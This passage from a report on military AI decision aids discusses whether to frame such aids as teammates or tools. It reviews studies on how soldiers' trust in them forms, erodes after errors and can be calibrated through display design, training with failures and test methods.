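
### Teammate or tool

Makers increasingly present such aids as colleagues. Luckey said Anduril was giving service members "a new teammate" rather than a new tool, according to Army Technology. Some researchers take a similar view for reasons other than marketing.

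Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the roles of machines in military command are "shifting from tools to teammates". They start from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to do the job. They argue that human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages every step, which becomes impractical when one soldier has many robots. They propose that people should command such machines rather than control them.

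Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, also describe the AI as an adaptive teammate, which learns from its operator while the operator learns from it. They built a simulation, with no human participants, in which the machine's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness - 0.25 × uncertainty

At the simulation's starting values, this is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 - 0.25 × 0.35. The last two terms cancel, so trust alone increases the machine's authority. That would be reasonable if trust always followed competence, but Holbrook's participants trusted a robot that was guessing. In the simulation, after about half an hour, trust collapsed faster than oversight could reduce the machine's autonomy, and the team abruptly withdrew the machine's authority.

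The main argument for calling an aid a tool concerns responsibility. A phrase such as "the machine decided" can make it harder to see which people designed, approved and relied on the machine. In 2019, countries in the UN discussions on autonomous weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that policymakers should not attribute human traits to these technologies. However, that principle addresses policy on autonomous weapons and does not regulate the voice or name of a decision aid.

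Mission command gives some support to the view of AI as a tool. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine, under which a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability. A human subordinate can be held accountable for exceeding an order, but an AI agent cannot. Hepworth and colleagues reach mixed conclusions on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

The partnership view is more persuasive about how an aid should behave than about what to call it. A good teammate volunteers bad news and speaks up when a colleague is wrong, and designers who think only of tools may build an aid that gives information only when asked. But an aid can present contrary evidence unprompted without having a first name or claiming to share the soldier's goals. None of the experiments above changed only the word "teammate", so the word's effect on reliance is unknown,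 and not all soldiers see AI as a teammate. Until someone tests this, "aid" is the safer word in training and on the screen, because it does not suggest that the software shares the blame.

### Whether trust is the right goal

Both views usually assume that operators should learn to trust the aid to the right degree. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argued that this goal is too narrow for many decisions and can make it harder to align the aid with what the person is trying to achieve.

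Their example is a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI aid correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, since the path was shorter. But the hiker had also wondered whether to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced, and the recommendation did not address any of those options.

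Calibrated trust requires a known correct answer to measure the aid against, and it assumes that the person's goals and options are settled before the aid gives advice. Benk and Sokol accept that this works for well-defined problems. They argue that in open-ended problems, trusting the aid is only one way to deal with uncertainty, and that an aid may help more by clarifying the goals and alternatives than by picking an option.

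They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and admit that their standard is hard to apply. Few people would call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, however careful the reasoning. People conducting military inquiries are also tempted to judge a decision by its outcome.

Combat identification includes questions with a correct answer, such as whether a vehicle is an ambulance, so calibrated trust is still the right aim for labels. It also includes questions such as whether a platoon should cross a street now, which have no answer that testers could have checked in advance. An operator can ask a conversational aid both kinds of question in the same way, and it can answer both in the same confident tone, so an operator who has found it reliable about vehicles may trust it equally about the street.

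The aid could show the difference in how it replies. For the vehicle, it can give an identity and a tested level of confidence. For the street, it should give no confidence figure, but could list what nobody has observed recently, the platoon's alternatives to crossing, and how long the platoon can wait.

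## How trust forms, fails and recovers with use

An operator who has seen an aid label twenty vehicles correctly will probably believe its label for the twenty-first. That is sensible if the next vehicle and the conditions resemble the earlier ones, but a change in weather, terrain or software can make the aid's record a poor predictor of its accuracy.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied research on trust between people to trust in machines. They describe three kinds of information that support it:

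- Performance: what the aid does, including how often it is right.
- Process: how the aid works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose: what its designers built it for, and whether the operator is using it that way.

Suppose an operator knows that an aid labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly, that it works from shapes in daylight video, and that engineers built it to find armour on open ground. In a town at dusk, the operator may still find the accuracy figure reassuring, but knowing how the aid works and what it was built for gives the operator a reason to doubt it before it makes a mistake.

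Trust that rests on a single kind of information is fragile. An operator who knows only an aid's success rate cannot tell whether its first error is a rare accident or a sign that it does not work in the current conditions. Lee and See also argue that feelings influence people's reasoning about trust more than the reverse. A frightening mistake may therefore make an operator distrust an aid for longer than its record justifies.

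### What soldiers want to know

For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues at the US Army's Armaments Center asked soldiers what they would need from AI-enabled weapons. They collected answers at exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Most respondents were American, and some may have answered more than one questionnaire.

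| Subject | Respondents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous lethal weapons | 88 | 15 open questions |
| Robots on the battlefield | 140 | Agreement with 10 statements |
| Confidence an AI must report before the soldier acts | 22 | 18 questions about a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle |
| The same, under strict and permissive rules of engagement | 10 | 16-question pilot |

Soldiers wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, how accurately it does so, how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. They most valued trying the system themselves in many difficult conditions, followed by the experience of other soldiers who had done so. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the product. Most of this information concerns performance and process, and a single accuracy figure would provide little of it.

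The respondents expected such systems to make units more effective, but did not see them as teammates, "battle buddies" or substitutes for human fighters. This gives some support to calling decision software an aid rather than a teammate, although the soldiers were asked about robots and weapons, not software that talks. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides from the same research, lists simplicity, reliability and not slowing the unit down as the most frequent requests. Soldiers also wanted an emergency stop and a clear display of the system's status. They were sceptical of voice commands, which companies are now building headsets around, because battle is chaotic.

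Soldiers' answers about accuracy seem inconsistent. Those who answered the confidence questionnaires would act, on average, when an AI reported 70 to 80 percent confidence. But in the open questions, soldiers demanded at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly forces and civilians.

These figures come from different questionnaires and measure different things. An aid could give 80 labels that are right 95 percent of the time and 20 that are right 75 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 91 percent, which meets the lower demand, but a soldier acting on one of the weaker labels would be wrong one time in four. Acting at 75 percent confidence cannot, however, be reconciled with a demand for no friendly fire at all. A designer who set a display's "high confidence" band at 75 percent because soldiers asked for it would therefore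 ignore what soldiers wrote elsewhere.

Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that too few people answered the confidence questions to set any threshold. They also knew little about the respondents, found some of their own questions hard to read, and did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough. They recommend asking about a specific system after soldiers have used it, because many of these answers were speculation.

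### First use

Operators bring expectations to an aid they have never used. Lee and See describe research in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, relied on it more than students did. Reputation and gossip can also shape trust before any direct contact.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether general experience with AI affects reliance. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

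Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more understand the technology's limits.

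That is plausible, but the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The fall to 16 percent could mean that experienced people resisted bad advice, ignored good advice or needed less help. The most knowledgeable group, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, also had only 25 people.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and looked separately at responses to wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the civilians 18.2 percent.

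Military education may have helped, but the study cannot establish that. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for civilians. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures adjust for differences in practice scores and AI background, neither of which predicted who followed wrong advice. The two groups may differ in other, unmeasured ways, and the cadets are not yet experienced operators.

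Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when the instructions described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring phrase. Soldiers should get the actual test results, including the conditions in which the aid did badly.

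An aid's first few results can also have a lasting effect on trust. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people whose first AI suggestion was correct relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than people whose first suggestion was wrong. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes related research in which people carried expectations from one task to the next and revised them slowly. A demonstration that includes only easy successes may therefore set trust too high for weeks, so an operator's first session should also include typical failures.

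### A run of successes

Twenty correct labels in a row are weaker evidence that an aid is reliable than they seem. An aid that is right only 86 percent of the time would produce such a run about once in twenty attempts. If all twenty vehicles were trucks in daylight, the run also gives little evidence of how well the aid would label ambulances at dusk.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes research in which repeated success made operators complacent, so that a more reliable aid did more harm when it finally failed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

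Complacency can also reinforce itself. An operator who accepts a label without checking it may remember it as another success. Suppose an aid gives 100 labels, five of them wrong, and the operator checks 20. The operator will find one error on average and may believe that the aid was right 99 times. A display that counts acceptances as successes would overstate the aid's accuracy in the same way. It should count only checked labels, as in "20 checked, 19 right".

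Long experience also makes trust slow to change. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people's judgement of an AI often lags behind its true performance. Suppose an aid has been right 190 times out of 200, and then smoke reduces its accuracy to 70 percent. After 20 cases in smoke, 14 of them right, an operator who gives every case equal weight would still estimate its reliability at 93 percent. The operator needs to count the cases in smoke separately, and the display can help by keeping that count.

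### False alarms and misses

Operators depend on an alerting aid when it alerts and when it does not. False alarms mainly make them less willing to act on alerts, and Lee and See note that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Misses mainly make operators less willing to stop searching when there is no alert. In Monfort's tank-search experiment, people searched longer when the aid missed more tanks. The two effects can overlap because an operator may take any error as a sign that the whole aid is poor.

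Two aids can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of errors. For example, two aids might each monitor 100 places, ten of which contain a threat. If the first misses five threats and gives no false alarms, and the second finds all ten but gives five false alarms, both are right about 95 places.

| | First aid | Second aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are correct | 5 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
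| Threats among places with no alert | 5 of 95 | 0 of 85 |
| What the operator should do | Keep searching where there is no alert | Check every alert |

An operator who moved from the first decision aid to the second without changing habits would trust the second one's alerts too much. Telling the operator that both are "95 percent accurate" would encourage this.

False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. An operator who looks where the aid points and finds a tractor learns of the error at once. A missed vehicle stays unknown until someone else finds it, so operators may trust the absence of an alert too much. The network could correct this by showing them misses, for example with the message "Drone 2 found a vehicle here that this aid did not mark".

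### After a visible error

Operators may draw the wrong conclusion even from an error that everyone can see. Parakh and Feigh had 26 video game players command five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another how many in attack. Players made a decision every minute, and each game ended with a final score.

The best scores came from sending defenders late and gradually, contrary to the defence adviser's recommendation. After a bad result, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack, a change that had less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They inferred this from what players changed, so some players may have been experimenting. Still, blame is hard to assign correctly because players cannot tell from a final score which of many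 earlier choices caused it.

A wrong symbol in a fire-control network may come from the recognition model, an old position report or the fusion software. An operator who blames the recognition model when the position report was at fault may start rejecting the model's good labels while still trusting bad position data. A notice about the error should therefore read "cause unknown" until someone has established which part failed, and then name that part.

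### Repairing trust

Repair should bring trust back into line with the aid's reliability, even if trust ends up lower than before. Research on repair has concentrated on correcting errors and explaining them. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried both in a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The system estimated the gap between a user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, and responded when the gap grew too large.

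When users trusted the chatbot too much, the design called for an explanation. In practice, correcting the answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases. Six cases from 15 civilian sessions are weak evidence. A correction can also narrow the gap by raising the estimate, which depended partly on an observer's judgement, without changing the user's trust.

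Reporting an error is still worthwhile on a weapons display, because other people may be acting on the wrong label. The correction should reach everyone who received that label and show both the old and new versions, such as "Track 12: was hostile, now friend. Reply received 11:04." An apology gives the operator no useful information, and if the aid apologizes each time but repeats the mistake, it may restore trust that its performance doesn't justify.

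An explanation of a failure helps if it lets the operator predict the next one. "The model confuses combine harvesters with armour at long range" does this, but "low image quality" barely does. An aid's first explanation of its own mistake may be wrong, for the same reasons that its explanation of a correct answer may be, so a later finding from people who have rerun the images through the aid deserves more weight.

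A track record by condition comes closest to what the surveyed soldiers requested. It might look like this for an invented aid:

| Condition | Checked labels that were right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 188 of 200 | 94% |
| Dusk | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Smoke | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| All | 225 of 250 | 90% |

The overall figure of 90 percent does not describe any of the three conditions well. The number of checks matters too, because ten are too few to establish the aid's accuracy in smoke. The record also requires someone to have established what each object was. In combat, units may check mainly the objects that are easy to reach, so the table could overstate the aid's accuracy. On a handheld, the operator needs only the row for current conditions.

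A software update can make all of this out of date. The 4th Infantry Division retrained its recognition model in a week, so soldiers could meet a changed aid several times in one deployment and might not notice. An aid that is 95 percent accurate averages one error in 20 labels. If an update cuts its accuracy to 85 percent, an operator still has about an 18 percent chance of seeing no more than one error in the next 20.

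An update notice should state what the aid may now do differently, such as "finds more vehicles under trees, but mislabels more farm machinery". The old track record should stay visible, labelled as the previous version's, and the new version's record should start from its test results. A notice alone may change little, since warning people that positions were late did not help in Bryant and Smith's experiment. Units could add a few minutes of practice on images that the two versions label differently. If there is no time for that before a mission, delaying a non-urgent update is probably safer.

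### Training with failures

Training can give operators some experience of failure before it is dangerous. Hawley and colleagues recommend that operators learn where an aid works well and where to doubt it, which other researchers call situation-specific trust. This requires developers to test the aid until it fails, find out why, and tell crews honestly. Research they cite suggests that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what kind of error to expect. The same research estimates that an aid is worse than none below about 75 percent reliability, though Monfort's results suggest that the threshold varies by task.

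After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Surprise matters because a crew that knows a failure is coming will look for it. But Hawley and colleagues warn that once a surprise becomes a regular part of the course, trainees learn it as one more drill and may not recognise a different failure of the same kind.

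Trainers can reduce this by varying the cause, timing and appearance of each failure. One exercise might include a false label, another might omit a vehicle, and a third might show old positions that look current. Trainers should also include many cases where the aid is right and the trainee's first impression is wrong. Trainees would learn to ignore an aid that failed half the time during a course, so the instructor should tell them afterwards how often it fails in normal use.

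Trainees also need some skill at the task itself. Automation can hide the cues that people need to become experts, and Hawley and colleagues question whether anyone can learn the job on automated equipment alone. A soldier who has never identified vehicles without an aid has little basis for disputing its labels. Trainees should therefore do some of their practice with the aid switched off.

This takes time that armies may not want to spend. In 2006, US Patriot operators could qualify in eight or nine months, while civilian air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

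### Stated trust and actual use

What people say about their trust may not predict what they do, although asking them is the easiest way to follow trust through training. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 active-duty Army aviators. Each completed four five-minute simulator trials, managing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and balancing resources. They could hand any of these to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable.

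The aviators completed one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after each trial. Those generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this automation, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used it. The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable.

The type of task mattered much more. Aviators chose to automate resource management on 59 of 68 opportunities and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch automation on when their workload was high. Automation raised their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

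With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use. The difference in reliability may also have been hard to notice, because the researchers created it by changing how quickly and closely the automation responded, and each trial was short. The aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and none had to accept or reject a label for a person or vehicle. Even so, the questionnaires barely predicted which of these aviators would rely on the automation.

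### Measuring appropriate reliance

According to Benk and Sokol, the usual test of appropriate trust is to vary how trustworthy an aid is and measure how much people rely on it. This can show that people use a good aid more than a bad one, but not whether they accept the right recommendations from either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares people's judgements with the aid's performance case by case, and separates the impression left by the introduction to the aid from what people learn by using it.

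Suppose two interfaces display the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 850 | 800 |

If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, A's operators make more right decisions in total. But they also follow three times as many wrong recommendations as B's. B's operators follow 40 fewer wrong recommendations and reject 90 more correct ones, so B is the better choice if following wrong advice is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. This will often be true for a label that could lead to an attack. Testers should therefore publish the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong recommendations.

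Studies of trust in decision aids should also record the operator's first judgement and separate the cases where the aid disagreed with it. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use good automated advice, in 44.4 percent of 516 trials, and civilians in 45.1 percent of 1,592. Each person had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 cadet trials and 1,560 civilian trials should have included any AI advice. The reported totals are close to these numbers, so they seem to include trials in which correct advice matched the person's first answer. People who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice, so the figures do not show how often people refused advice that would have corrected them.

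Acceptance rates do not reveal whether operators understood the situation. To find out, testers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask a few questions:

- Where was the nearest friendly unit, and how old was that information?
- Which object had conflicting reports?
- Who was standing near the marked vehicle?
- What was about to change?

The researchers compare the answers with the simulation's records. An operator may make the right decision by following the aid and still fail these questions, which would be a warning that the operator may decide wrongly in the next case. Some questions should be about people and objects the aid did not mark.

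The method has drawbacks. Participants who expect questions about friendly units may memorise their positions, so testers should vary the questions and their timing. An operator who cannot recall a fact may have known exactly where to find it on the screen. Freezing the task also interrupts it, so testers should run some trials without freezes to check that the freezes have not changed behaviour.

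### Testing rare failures

The failures that matter most may be rare, which makes them hard to study. If an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, most participants in a short experiment will never see an error. Researchers often make errors more common to get enough data, but people learn to check an aid that fails in a quarter of cases, so the results may make the interface look safer than it would be after months of success.

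A better test, like the one for stop controls, introduces a single failure without warning after long use of a reliable aid. Each operator can be tested this way only once, because the first failure makes people more alert. If 30 of 40 operators catch the failure, the true rate could be from about 59 to 87 percent. The test would need 59 operators, all of them catching the failure, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one operator in 20 would miss it.

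Few military studies have that many soldiers available for a single condition. Students or reservists could do the early comparisons, leaving the soldiers to test the designs that do well in them. Testers should also try several kinds of failure, since an operator who catches a wrong label may still overlook a frozen map.

### Tests with soldiers

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways to assess trust in military AI. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe its work on weapons with 114 soldiers at six events.

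| Event | Soldiers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Questionnaires and group discussion after imagined missions |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Questionnaires after each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Measures of performance and reliance, questionnaires and discussion |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Questionnaires before and after training and after missions |
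| Engineering event | 23 | Questionnaires before and after training and after exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Questionnaires before and after training and after use |

Researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the force-on-force exercises. They attached audio recorders and cameras to uniforms and packs, and recorded the planning, the missions and the later reviews. They then built the virtual environment around the same kinds of terrain and equipment, and included mistakes that operators and systems had made in earlier events.

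This is a good way to find problems that a laboratory would miss. In the live-fire event, all three drones broke, which ended the exercise and gave soldiers an unplanned reason for distrust. The repeated questionnaires can also show whether trust changes after training or only after soldiers have used the system.

The centre's own questionnaire did not work as intended. When Mezzacappa and colleagues analysed which answers went together, they found groups of questions about following the mission plan, danger, and comparison with a human soldier, plus a fourth group that made little sense. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The paper describes methods, and much of the recorded material had not yet been analysed, so it does not establish which interfaces lead soldiers to rely on an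 aid appropriately.

Field exercises and laboratory experiments have opposite weaknesses. In an exercise, weather, training and equipment all change together, and researchers may not know whether the aid was right in each case. In a laboratory, they know the right answer and can change one feature of the display at a time, but participants are often students who use the aid for an hour, with no unit reputation at stake, no commander waiting for an answer and no earlier experience of the aid failing.

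It is hard to predict how testing students instead of soldiers biases the results. Students may be careless because no lives are at stake, or may check more because they have no other tasks. Soldiers know more about the task, but they may be tired or under orders to use the equipment. The West Point results suggest that experiments on civilians can overestimate how often future officers follow wrong advice on a simple picture task, but they do not show how a sergeant would behave after six months with an aid that is nearly always right.

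Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that few US military research programmes on AI and autonomy studied trust in human-machine teams directly, and called for more experiments under operational conditions. The centre's work responds to that kind of gap. Researchers could now compare interfaces in its virtual environment, using failures already seen in the field. They could have soldiers return over several weeks to measure how they respond after a long run of successes.
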